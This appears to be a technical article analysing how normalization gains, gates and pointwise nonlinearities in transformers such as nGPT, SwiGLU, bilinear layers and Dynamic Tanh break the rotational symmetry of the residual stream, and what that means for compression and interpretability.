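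The placement of gains matters for compression. *ConQuR* (2026), a method for low-precision models, relies on the same pre-norm folds and shared rotation as QuaRot. In a model with output gains, folding the input gains is not enough for these methods, because $W_{\text{out}}$ still cannot absorb its share of the rotation.

An engineer can still rotate the model by replacing the output gain $D$ with the dense matrix $RD$. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, this increases the parameter count from 4,096 to 16.8 million. *Astro* (2026) raises this growth as an objection to rotating models in general. The objection matters little for a pre-norm gain, because the next matrix absorbs the result, but an output gain has no matrix after it that can do this.

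An option that needs less computation is to leave the stream in its original basis and rotate only each sublayer's normalized input at runtime. The reading matrices can undo that rotation, and applying a Hadamard rotation takes far less computation than multiplying by a dense matrix. This is enough for low-precision methods, but not for SliceGPT, which has to rotate the stream itself.

### Gains before the division

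A gain can also act on a sublayer's input just before the division:

$$N(\Lambda x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\Lambda x}{\lVert \Lambda x\rVert}.$$

Qiu and colleagues call their version PreAffine and also keep the usual gain after the division. *Dense Structural Compression of Transformers via Gauge-Correct Channel Removal* (Duersch, Es-Sebbani and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design, prescaled RMSNorm, so that coordinates can shrink to zero and be removed without a sudden change in the divisor.

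The gain $\Lambda$ affects the divisor, so it does not fold into the next matrix. Let it double the first of two coordinates:

| Input | Gain before the division | Gain after the division | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(5, 0)$ | $(1.41, 0)$ | $(2.83, 0)$ | 2 |
| $(3, 4)$ | $(1.18, 0.78)$ | $(1.70, 1.13)$ | 1.44 |
| $(0, 5)$ | $(0, 1.41)$ | $(0, 1.41)$ | 1 |

The outputs point in the same direction but differ by a factor that depends on the input. Duersch and colleagues found the same factor when they moved scale between a gain and the matrices after it, but they did not observe that it mattered in practice.

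In a trained model, one coordinate can have very different gains before and after the division. Qiu and colleagues report a coordinate with a gain of 7.19 before and 0.06 after. It strongly influences the divisor, and hence the size of all the other coordinates, but little of its own value reaches the sublayer.

If the gain is applied before normalization, single coordinates of the stream can be rescaled without changing the layer's output. When the writing matrices multiply the coordinates by a diagonal matrix $S$, the layer can replace its gain $\Lambda$ with $\Lambda S^{-1}$, since $\Lambda S^{-1}Sx = \Lambda x$. Ordinary RMSNorm does not allow this rescaling, but it does allow arbitrary rotations of the stream, which this layer does not. Here, all inputs with the same divisor lie on an ellipsoid whose axes are the coordinate axes, and a rotated stream would generally need a tilted ellipsoid.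 By the same steps as before, a rotation $R$ is allowed only if $R\Lambda^2R^\top$ is diagonal.

Changes of basis that are neither rotations nor scalings need a closer look. A single layer allows many of them: one can squash its ellipsoid into a sphere, rotate the sphere, and stretch it along the axes again. But every layer that reads the stream has its own $\Lambda$. For an invertible matrix $A$ to suit two layers, both

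$$A^{-\top}\Lambda_1^2A^{-1} \quad\text{and}\quad A^{-\top}\Lambda_2^2A^{-1}$$

must be diagonal. Multiplying the inverse of the first by the second shows that $A\,\Lambda_1^{-2}\Lambda_2^2\,A^{-1}$ is diagonal too. If the ratios between the two layers' squared gains all differ, $A$ must be a permutation-and-scaling matrix.

For a stream of 4,096 coordinates, placing a gain before the division replaces 8,386,560 continuous rotation parameters with 4,096 scales. The axes are then fixed as firmly as they are by ReLU, except that signs remain free. If even one normalization applied to the stream has no gain before its division, the scales must also be equal.

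### Gains on the skip path in nGPT

Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, redesigned the transformer so that every hidden vector has length 1. Each sublayer's normalized output $a$ pulls the stream $h$ toward itself, by a learned fraction $\alpha_i$ for each coordinate:

$$h_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha_i)\,h_i + \alpha_i a_i.$$

With $\alpha_i = 0.2$, coordinate $i$ becomes 80 percent of its old value plus 20 percent of the sublayer's. The network then rescales the resulting vector to length 1.

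This amounts to two gains, $1-\alpha$ on the skip path and $\alpha$ on a normalized output, with divisions before and after both. Because $1-\alpha$ sits where a post-norm gain would, the condition derived for post-norm gains applies to it. If the entries of $1-\alpha$ all differ in size, the only rotations left are reorderings with sign flips.

Skip-path gains can be folded away if none of them is zero and the network has no normalization. In $x_{\ell+1} = D_\ell x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)$, one can divide the stream at each depth by the product of all the gains before it and adjust the sublayers' matrices to compensate, which leaves no gain on the skip path. If the sublayers normalize their inputs, the same rescaling puts a gain before each normalization, so the axes stay fixed.

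Loshchilov and colleagues found that training gave the same results whether or not they forced the $\alpha_i$ to be positive. They explain this by a symmetry in which changing the sign of both $\alpha_i$ and the matching row of the output matrix leaves their product unchanged. This holds for the sublayer's contribution, but $\alpha_i$ also appears on the skip path, where going from 0.2 to $-0.2$ changes the factor from 0.8 to 1.2. The explanation is therefore incomplete, because the two settings compute different functions.

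nGPT also keeps the vectors in its weight matrices at length 1 along the stream's dimension. Rotations preserve length, so this rule alone would not disturb the rotation symmetry. It does mean that the matrices are not free linear maps. For example, the feed-forward unit has learned scales on its hidden activations that an ordinary transformer could store in the up and gate matrices. After training, one can fold those scales into the matrices, but the result no longer satisfies nGPT's own rule.

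The learned fractions averaged about 0.25 for attention and 0.37 for feed-forward units in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 0.20 and 0.32 in a 1-billion-parameter model. How much the axes matter in practice depends on how widely $\alpha$ varies between coordinates, which these averages don't show. If every $\alpha_i$ in a layer were equal, the gain would be a single number and every rotation would remain a symmetry.

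The design reached a given accuracy in 4 to 20 times fewer training steps than a standard transformer, with a larger reduction for longer texts, but each step took 60 to 80 percent longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) reduced this extra time by replacing the final rescaling with a constant. It kept the vector $\alpha$ and the division on the sublayer's output, so this version still favours the axes. *Training nGPT* (2026) extends the original design to mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their feed-forward units for each token.

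### Query and key gains

Many recent models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, normalize queries and keys before taking their dot product, which keeps attention scores from growing too large. Each normalization applies a gain after its division. The division prevents the gain from being folded into the rows of the query or key matrix, and only the dot product follows the gain, so there is no later matrix to fold it into.

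Write $u$ and $v$ for the normalized query and key, and $D_q$ and $D_k$ for their gains. Without rotary position encoding, the score is proportional to

$$u^\top D_qD_k\,v.$$

Only the product of the query and key gains matters, so one can merge them into a single vector, but no free matrix can absorb that vector. Without gains, one could rotate queries and keys together in any way, but gains whose products all differ in size allow only reorderings and sign flips. A single number in place of the vector, as in the standard transformer that Franke and colleagues used for comparison, would still allow every rotation.

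These restrictions apply to the axes inside an attention head. They do not affect rotations of the residual stream, because the query and key matrices undo them before the normalization.

Rotary encoding complicates the merger. Models such as Qwen3 apply it after the gains, so the score becomes $u^\top D_qR(\tau)D_k\,v$. For one pair of coordinates with query gains $(a, b)$ and key gains $(c, e)$, the matrix in the middle is

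$$\begin{pmatrix} ac\cos\theta & -ae\sin\theta \\ bc\sin\theta & be\cos\theta \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle for the distance between the tokens. The products $ac$ and $be$ no longer determine everything. Query gains of $(2, 1)$ with key gains of $(1, 2)$ give the same scores at distance zero as query gains of $(2, 2)$ with key gains of $(1, 1)$, because the products are 2 in both cases. At a quarter turn, the entries are $-4$ and 1 for the first choice and $-2$ and 2 for the second.

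Without gains, each pair has one free angle, but *GaugeQuant* leaves these angles unused because they are too few to spread out large values. With gains, a pair keeps its free angle only if its two query gains are equal in size and its two key gains are too. Otherwise, the pair can be rotated only by multiples of 90 degrees, with the gains swapped where necessary.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that rescaling a head's query weights normally requires the opposite rescaling of its key weights to keep the attention scores unchanged. A model that normalizes queries and keys doesn't need the second rescaling, because normalizing the queries already removes the change in scale, apart from the effect of the small constant $\epsilon$. The same holds for rescaling the key weights.

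nGPT applies its gains after the rotary encoding. The two vectors then merge again, and Loshchilov and colleagues use just one. This order has a side effect. Unless both coordinates of a pair share a gain, the score depends on the tokens' absolute positions and not only on the distance between them.

A single head can mix the two cases. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), the full-attention layers of Gemma 4 rotate only a quarter of the coordinate pairs. For any query and key gains in such a layer, the merger is exact on the unrotated coordinates but generally fails on the rotated ones. The paper's software can also normalize value vectors, but without a learned gain, so one can still rotate the values and undo the rotation in attention's output matrix.

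### The final gain with tied embeddings

The final gain is harder to fold in models that save memory by using one matrix $E$, with a row for every token, both to look up embeddings and to score the next token. The scores are $EDn$. Storing $ED$ in place of $E$ would give the right scores but also multiply every embedding by $D$ at the start of the network.

Rotating such a model means replacing $E$ with $ER^\top$ in both places. The stream starts out correctly rotated, and the scores become

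$$ER^\top D'Rn.$$

If the columns of $E$ are linearly independent, as they normally are, these equal the old scores for every $n$ only if $D' = RDR^\top$. $R$ must again keep a diagonal matrix diagonal, so if the final gains all differ, $R$ can only reorder coordinates and flip signs. This one gain vector is enough to restrict $R$ across the whole stream, even if every other gain in the model folds.

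The separate output copy mentioned earlier removes this restriction but adds many parameters. Llama 3.2 1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a stream of 2,048 coordinates, so a copy adds about 263 million parameters. Keeping the shared matrix and inserting the dense matrix $RDR^\top$ between the last division and the scoring step adds only 4.2 million.

### Rewriting a model or staying within its architecture

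For tied embeddings, then, the answer to "can we rotate this model?" depends on what may be added. The same is true of the other gains that restrict the residual stream. An engineer who only needs the same outputs may insert a matrix wherever one is missing:

| Gain | Addition that allows any rotation of the stream |
|---|---|
| Post-norm | A matrix $RDR^\top$ on each skip connection |
| On a normalized output | A matrix $RD$ in place of each output gain |
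| Before the division | A matrix $\Lambda R^\top$ in place of each such gain |
| nGPT's $\alpha$ | One matrix on the skip path and one on the output, for each sublayer |
| Final gain, tied embeddings | One matrix $RDR^\top$, or an untied copy of the embedding |

With these additions, every trained model in this section can be rewritten in a rotated basis without changing its outputs, but the rewritten model has a different, larger architecture. A model with 64 sublayers and a stream of 4,096 coordinates would need about 1.07 billion extra parameters to replace its output gains.

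Closure under rotation is a separate property of the original architecture. It holds if, for every parameter setting and every rotation, the architecture has another setting that computes the same function with a rotated stream. A pre-norm transformer with RMSNorm and separate embeddings has this property, even with its gains, because its existing matrices can supply the corrections. The designs in the table do not, and this is the sense in which a constant gain can be symmetry-breaking.

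## Gates and other scales that depend on the input

A constant gain restricts the choice of axes only where no free matrix can absorb it, but a gate can do so even with free matrices on both sides, because its multipliers change with the input.

For any single input, a gate is a diagonal matrix. Suppose a gate takes the values $(1, 0.5)$ for one input and $(0.5, 1)$ for another, and the row $W = (1, 1)$ multiplies the gated vector. Folding the gate into $W$ gives the row $(1, 0.5)$ for the first input and $(0.5, 1)$ for the second. The network can store only one of these rows, and each is wrong for the other input.

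*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies this idea to whole language models. Freezing the gates, the divisors in the normalization layers and the attention weights at their values for one prompt makes the rest of the model linear. One matrix per token, applied to that token's embedding, then reproduces the model's output vector. In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the relative error was about $10^{-6}$ at 32-bit precision. The matrices cannot replace the model's weights, because they differ for every prompt and stop being accurate even for embeddings close to the original ones.

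A gate that multiplies all coordinates by the same number, such as the division in RMSNorm, cannot be folded either, but it commutes with every rotation. A gate can break rotational symmetry only if it multiplies different coordinates by different numbers.

### Why a varying gate fixes the axes

Let $s(t)$ be the vector of gate values for input $t$, with no entry equal to zero. Suppose we change basis before the gate with an invertible matrix $A$, let the gate take new values $s'(t)$, and correct the result afterwards with a fixed invertible matrix $B$. This works if

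$$\mathrm{diag}(s'(t))\,A = B\,\mathrm{diag}(s(t)) \quad\text{for every input } t.$$

The new gate values cannot be zero, because the other three matrices are invertible. Comparing the entries in row $i$ and column $j$ gives

$$s'_i(t)\,a_{ij} = b_{ij}\,s_j(t).$$

Suppose row $i$ of $A$ had two nonzero entries, $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ik}$. Then $s'_i(t)$ would be a fixed multiple of both $s_j(t)$ and $s_k(t)$, so the ratio $s_j(t)/s_k(t)$ would be the same for every input. If this ratio varies with the input for every pair of coordinates, each row of $A$ has just one nonzero entry. Since $A$ is invertible, it must be a permutation-and-scaling matrix.

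In the example above, the ratio is 2 for one input and 0.5 for the other, so the two coordinates cannot mix. A constant gain has fixed ratios, so it restricts nothing here. The same is true of a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input, since one can fold the vector and keep the number.

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* compares constant gains across layers in a similar way. A single gate is enough to fix the axes because its values vary across inputs.

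Even a permutation passes through a gate only if the gate values move with the coordinates. In ordinary networks, training sets the matrix that computes the gate, so one can reorder its rows to match. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) deliberately prevents this by multiplying a vector $x$ by the gate $\mathrm{sigmoid}(Fx)$, where $F$ is a random matrix that stays fixed during training. With probability 1, no reordering or separate rescaling of the coordinates passes through this operation.

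### The gated feed-forward layer

Most current language models use a feed-forward unit called SwiGLU:

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big[(W_{\text{up}}x)\odot \mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big],\qquad \mathrm{swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the normalized input, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units, and Shazeer proposed SwiGLU and other variants in 2020. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

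Each hidden unit has one row in the up matrix, one row in the gate matrix and one column in the down matrix. Multiplying the up row by any nonzero number and dividing the down column by the same number leaves the output unchanged, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows. The number can be negative because the up branch has no nonlinearity.

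The gate row has no free scale. Doubling it multiplies the unit's output by 2.41 when the gate's input was 1 but by 0.89 when it was $-1$, so no fixed change to the down column can correct both. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that a SwiGLU layer nevertheless has as many free scales as a plain ReLU layer of the same width. These scales connect the matrices before and after the ReLU in the plain layer, and the up and down matrices in SwiGLU.

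Other gated layers differ in what they allow on the gate branch:

| Layer | Activation on the gate branch | Scales on the gate row | Scales on the up row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | Sigmoid | None | Any nonzero number |
| SwiGLU, GEGLU | Swish, GELU | None | Any nonzero number |
| ReGLU | ReLU | Positive | Any nonzero number |
| Bilinear | None | Any nonzero number | Any nonzero number |

Reordering the hidden units also leaves the layer's output unchanged, provided that both branches and the down matrix change together. Rotating the hidden units generally changes the output, so *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) treats SwiGLU's matrices differently from ordinary linear layers when it derives rules for updating weights.

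These symmetries limit what an analyst can conclude from a hidden unit's activation. Its sign is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both the up row and the down column leaves the output unchanged. Its size is also arbitrary, because an activation of 10 with a down column of length 0.1 has the same effect as an activation of 1 with a column of length 1. A ranking of units by activation alone therefore depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying each activation by the length of its down column removes this dependence.

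SwiGLU fixes the axes of the hidden space between its matrices. The residual stream enters only through $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$, which are dense and can undo a rotation of the stream. SwiGLU therefore gives an analyst a reason to study single hidden units, but not single coordinates of the stream.

### Bilinear layers and tensor decompositions

The bilinear layer leaves out the activation function:

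$$y = P\big[(Wx)\odot(Vx)\big].$$

According to Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, it performs almost as well as SwiGLU in language models. Although both branches are linear, the layer still singles out hidden axes. Write $p = Wx$ and $q = Vx$. With two hidden units, the hidden vector is $(p_1q_1,\, p_2q_2)$. Rotating $p$ and $q$ by the earlier matrix $Q$ turns the first coordinate into

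$$(0.6p_1 - 0.8p_2)(0.6q_1 - 0.8q_2),$$

which contains the cross terms $p_1q_2$ and $p_2q_1$. No matrix can produce these from $p_1q_1$ and $p_2q_2$.

This argument treats $p$ and $q$ as independent, but both come from the same $x$. Whether a different set of hidden units could compute the same function is a question about tensor decompositions. Let $p_a$ be column $a$ of $P$, and let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be row $a$ of $W$ and $V$. The weights of the layer combine into a three-dimensional array of numbers, or third-order tensor:

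$$T = \sum_{a=1}^r p_a\otimes w_a\otimes v_a, \qquad T_{ijk} = \sum_{a=1}^r P_{ia}W_{aj}V_{ak}.$$

Each hidden unit contributes one term to a decomposition of the gated layer's third-order tensor. Such decompositions are often unique, apart from the order of the terms and the scaling of the factors within each term. Without a gate, the layer would give a matrix product $PW$, which equals $(PM)(M^{-1}W)$ for every invertible $M$, so its hidden basis would be arbitrary.

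The best-known condition for this is Kruskal's theorem, which *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) states and proves again. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest $k$ for which every $k$ of them are linearly independent. If the three sets of vectors have Kruskal ranks $k_P$, $k_W$ and $k_V$, the decomposition is unique whenever

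$$2r \le k_P + k_W + k_V - 2.$$

*Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that in the simplest case, two of the sets are linearly independent and no two vectors in the remaining set are proportional.

For example, let two hidden units compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. If a single output adds them, the result is the squared length of $x$, and rotating the rows of $W$ and $V$ does not change this output. The condition fails here, because it would require $4 \le 1 + 2 + 2 - 2$. If each unit feeds its own output, all three Kruskal ranks are 2 and the condition holds.

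For a stream of $d$ coordinates, the theorem covers at most $1.5d - 1$ hidden units (*Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors*, 2020), because a Kruskal rank cannot exceed the number of coordinates in its vectors. Feed-forward layers typically have more hidden units than this, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Their decompositions may still be unique, since the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

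There is also a gap between the tensor and the function. Because $x$ enters twice, the output depends only on the part of $T$ that stays the same when its last two indices trade places. Take the layer with outputs $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ again, and replace its second hidden unit with

$$(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2.$$

Subtracting this unit from the first one gives $x_2^2$, so a new down matrix can reproduce both outputs. The new hidden units are not a reordering or rescaling of the old ones, even though the original tensor satisfied Kruskal's condition.

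A stricter condition rules this out. Suppose the $2r$ vectors $w_a$ and $v_a$ are linearly independent, and so are the columns $p_a$. In any equivalent layer with $r$ hidden units, each unit must compute a combination of the original products. Written as a symmetric matrix, a combination of two or more of these products has rank at least 4, but a single hidden unit has rank at most 2, so no unit can combine several of the original products. This proof covers only layers with at most half as many hidden units as input coordinates. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (2018) studies a more general family of decompositions, whose terms combine a vector with a low-rank matrix, as these symmetric units do.

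Pearce and colleagues avoid the question by not relying on the hidden units. They choose an output direction $u$ and combine the weights into one symmetric matrix:

$$u^\top y = x^\top S x, \qquad S = \tfrac12\sum_a (u^\top p_a)\,(w_av_a^\top + v_aw_a^\top).$$

The layer's function determines $S$ completely, whichever hidden units compute that function. Decomposing $S$ into eigenvectors $e_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ gives $u^\top y = \sum_i \lambda_i(e_i^\top x)^2$, a weighted sum of squares with no cross terms between eigenvectors.

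In small classifiers of handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors resembled pen strokes. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on model size. Pearce and colleagues also examined three language models, taking the output directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into features. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate the activation with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. One example they selected by hand was a circuit that responds to negation, as in "not good".

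Eigenvectors can always be chosen to be orthogonal, but a model's features need not be orthogonal. Pearce and colleagues expect this to limit the method when many eigenvalues matter. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies related layers to language model activations and finds that the input subspace they recover is stable, although the individual components vary. Separately trained autoencoders need not compute the same function, so this result does not test the uniqueness theorems, but it suggests that the subspace is more trustworthy than any single component.

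### Scales that depend on a condition

Some networks compute their scales from a separate condition $c$, usually together with a shift:

$$h \mapsto \gamma(c)\odot h + \beta(c).$$

FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) computes a scale $\gamma(c)$ and a shift $\beta(c)$ for each feature from a condition $c$, such as a question about an image. Diffusion transformers generate images by removing noise in many steps, and their adaptive layer norm computes scales and shifts from the current denoising step and the requested class. For a fixed $c$, the next matrix $W$ becomes $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma(c))$ and its bias gains $W\beta(c)$, as with a constant gain.

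Each condition needs its own set of folded weights, so a diffusion transformer with 1,000 classes and 50 steps would need 50,000 sets. Folding makes sense only if the engineer fixes the condition, for instance to answer one question about many images. Diffusion transformers also scale each sublayer's output by a vector computed from the condition. For a fixed condition, this vector folds backwards into the sublayer's last matrix, as LayerScale's vector does.

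Squeeze-and-excitation, a design for image networks, averages each channel over the image and computes a gate for every channel from these averages. Because the gates depend on the image, a matrix with the gates folded in would be correct only for that image. A network can still fold the scales into its weights as it runs. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu and colleagues describe work by Karras and colleagues on the image generator StyleGAN, in which convolution weights computed for each input apply the scaling.

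Adaptive layer norm scales the normalized copy of the residual stream before any dense matrix is applied. If the ratios between the scales vary across conditions and the next matrix has linearly independent columns, the proof above applies to the axes of the residual stream. For one fixed condition, the scales are constant and do not restrict the axes.

### Gates in recurrent and highway networks

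Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, updates its state by

$$h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t\odot\tilde h_t,$$

where it computes the gate $z_t$ and the candidate $\tilde h_t$ from the current input and the previous state. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, uses separate gates for keeping old memory and adding new memory. Highway networks blend each layer's input with its output in much the same way as a GRU blends old and new states. nGPT's update has this form too, but with fractions that stay constant after training.

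No dense matrix acts on the old state as it passes through the gate, so varying gates fix the state's axes. In GRUs and LSTMs, the candidate also comes from a tanh, so the only remaining symmetries are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Replacing the gate vector with a single number would make the blending step compatible with rotations, but the tanh would still rule them out.

### Gates on attention outputs

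Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention. The best one multiplies each head's output $o$ by a gate computed from the normalized hidden vector $x$ of the current token:

$$o' = o\odot\mathrm{sigmoid}(W_\theta x).$$

The output matrix then multiplies $o'$. Without the gate, the values allow any invertible change of basis. A gate with one number per head preserves all of these changes, because a single number commutes with every matrix. A gate with a separate number for each coordinate allows only permutations and nonzero scaling of the coordinates. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of continuous parameters in the change of basis from 16,384 to 128.

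The main comparison used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

| Added after attention | Perplexity | Changes of basis left inside a head |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.026 | All invertible maps |
| Constant vector for each head | 5.917 | All invertible maps |
| RMSNorm for each head | 5.847 | Rotations and an overall scale |
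| Gate with one number per head | 5.792 | All invertible maps |
| Gate with one number per coordinate | 5.761 | Permutations and nonzero scales |

The gate with one number per head achieved 88 percent of the largest improvement in perplexity. It added 1.6 million parameters, compared with 201 million for the gate on every coordinate. Most of the improvement therefore did not require singling out coordinates. Extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement, because using 201 million for more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

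Gating also reduced attention to the first token in the text. Without a gate, that token received an average of 46.7 percent of attention, a pattern known as an attention sink. Its share fell to 7.3 percent with one gate per head and 4.8 percent with one per coordinate. The average size of the largest activations fell from 1,053 to 98 and 94 respectively.

A gate that does not depend on the input is a useful control. Qiu and colleagues trained a set of numbers for each head, passed them through a sigmoid and multiplied the head's output by the result. After training, these multipliers are the same for every input, so the output matrix can absorb them and the model can compute no new functions. The model still improved over one with no gate. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to added nonlinearity, but unless the improvement was chance variation between runs, it must have come from the multipliers'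 effect on training.

A gate's position determines which axes it affects. Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate for each coordinate after the output matrix, where it multiplies what attention adds to the residual stream. This gate fixes the axes of the stream because no matrix comes between it and the addition. The gate had almost no effect on perplexity, which was 6.017.

Their model used grouped-query attention, with 32 query heads sharing 4 sets of values, so a change of basis for the values must work for all eight heads in a group. With a gate on every coordinate, two value coordinates could mix only if their gate values stayed proportional in all eight heads. The heads must also share the remaining scales, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes for grouped-query attention without a gate.

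### The gate in GatedNorm

Qiu and colleagues, again in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, moved the gate to the vector that a sublayer reads from the stream. Their GatedNorm first computes an ordinary RMSNorm output $y$, and then

$$y' = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(G_2\,\mathrm{swish}(G_1y)\big)\odot y.$$

The matrix $G_1$ compresses $y$ to a few numbers, for example 16, and $G_2$ expands them to one gate value per coordinate. This adds few parameters.

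The constant gain inside the RMSNorm still folds. Write $y = \mathrm{diag}(g)\,n$, where $n$ is the vector after the division, and let $s$ be the gate. Diagonal matrices commute with each other, so the reading matrix computes

$$W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,n = \big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,n.$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ can therefore absorb the gain despite the gate between them. $G_1$ also takes $y$ as input, so it must absorb the gain too, or the gate would change.

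The gate $s$ itself remains, and it acts on the stream's coordinates before any dense matrix mixes them. It can still single out thousands of axes even though its signal is compressed to 16 numbers. When all 16 numbers are zero, every gate value is 0.5, so the ratio between any two is 1. That ratio stays at 1 as the 16 numbers vary freely around zero only if the two coordinates have identical rows in $G_2$. If all the rows differ and $W_{\text{in}}$ has linearly independent columns, only permutations and scales can pass through the gate. The division before the gate allows only rotations and an overall scale, so the stream's coordinates can only be reordered, have their signs flipped, or be rescaled together.

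Rotating the stream of such a model would require a dense matrix before each gate to undo the rotation. Qiu and colleagues also tested a single gate value for the whole vector. This version commutes with rotations, so $G_1$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ can absorb them as usual, but it performed worse than the per-coordinate gate.

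## Pointwise nonlinearities, softmax competition and expert routing

GatedNorm's gate acts directly on the residual stream, so it fixes the stream's axes. SwiGLU's gate doesn't fix them, because a dense matrix separates it from the stream. The same check works for any nonlinear operation in a transformer: whether it breaks rotation symmetry, and in which space.

### Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, removed every normalization layer from a transformer and put a pointwise function, one that acts on each coordinate separately, in its place:

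$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta.$$

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) learns a single number $\alpha$ per layer, along with a gain $\gamma$ and a bias $\beta$ that have one entry per coordinate. The gain and bias come after the tanh and just before the reading matrices, so they fold into those matrices as they do in LayerNorm. The tanh does not fold, and it acts on the stream's coordinates before any matrix has mixed them.

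For the vector $(2, 0)$, with $\alpha = 1$ and no gain or bias, DyT gives $(\tanh 2, 0) = (0.964, 0)$. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives $(1.414, 1.414)$. The tanh then turns both coordinates into 0.888, and rotating back gives $(1.256, 0)$. RMSNorm gives $(1.414, 0)$ with or without the rotations.

The theorem by Godfrey and colleagues rules out every correction other than rotating back, because tanh is not linear. Only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates pass through tanh, so no continuous rotation of the stream remains a symmetry. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) finds the same group for the sine function, which is also odd, meaning that $f(-x) = -f(x)$. DyT also leaves an overall scale free, since doubling the whole stream and halving every $\alpha$ changes nothing.

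Geometrically, RMSNorm places its outputs on a sphere, which looks the same after any rotation. Tanh confines its outputs to a cube with faces at $-1$ and 1, and the only rotations that map a cube onto itself are reorderings and sign flips of the axes.

Zhu and colleagues chose tanh after plotting the outputs of trained LayerNorms against their inputs. In deeper layers, the points from many tokens together formed an S-shaped curve. Each token's points lay on a straight line, because LayerNorm divides all of a token's coordinates by the same number, and the curve appeared only when lines with different slopes were combined. DyT approximates this curve by applying tanh to each coordinate separately, so it lacks the shared divisor that made RMSNorm compatible with rotations.

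The shared divisor also lets one coordinate affect the others. If the stream changes from $(2, 0.5)$ to $(20, 0.5)$, RMSNorm shrinks the second coordinate from 0.343 to 0.035, while DyT gives 0.462 both times. Qiu and colleagues consider this influence essential for training. Their 2-billion-parameter language model diverged with DyT except at a low learning rate, where its loss was 2.216, compared with 1.964 for RMSNorm. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with DyT and came within 0.01 of RMSNorm's loss, after adding a learned scale to the embeddings and adjusting the starting value of $\alpha$. So DyT can work in large language models, but it seems sensitive to the training setup.

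### Nearly linear inputs

How strongly DyT favours the axes depends on the size of its inputs. Near zero, $\tanh z \approx z - z^3/3$, and only the cubic term breaks the rotation symmetry. With $\alpha = 0.1$ instead of 1, the two routes for $(2, 0)$ give 0.1974 and 0.1987, a difference of 0.7 percent instead of 30 percent.

*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured this effect in a 16-layer residual network with the activation $\tanh(gx)$, trained on handwritten digits. The error in commuting with rotations fell from 0.635 at $g = 1$ to 0.373 at $g = 0.1$ and 0.121 at $g = 0.02$.

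In the LayerNorms that Zhu and colleagues plotted, about 99 percent of the points lay in the nearly linear middle of the curve. If a trained DyT layer behaves similarly, most of its dependence on the axes comes from a few very large coordinates, but that dependence still rules out an exact rotation of the stream.

### Deriving Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm

Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, derived DyT from RMSNorm, and the derivation makes it easy to see where the symmetry disappears. Let $y$ be the output of RMSNorm without its gain, for a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates. Its derivatives are

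$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{y_iy_j}{d}\right),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Stollenwerk drops the terms with $i \neq j$ and replaces the length $\lVert x\rVert$ with a constant. Writing that constant as $1/\alpha$ leaves a separate equation for each coordinate,

$$\frac{dy_i}{dx_i} = \alpha\sqrt d\left(1 - \frac{y_i^2}{d}\right),$$

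whose solution with $y_i = 0$ at $x_i = 0$ is $y_i = \sqrt d\,\tanh(\alpha x_i)$. The gain can absorb the factor $\sqrt d$.

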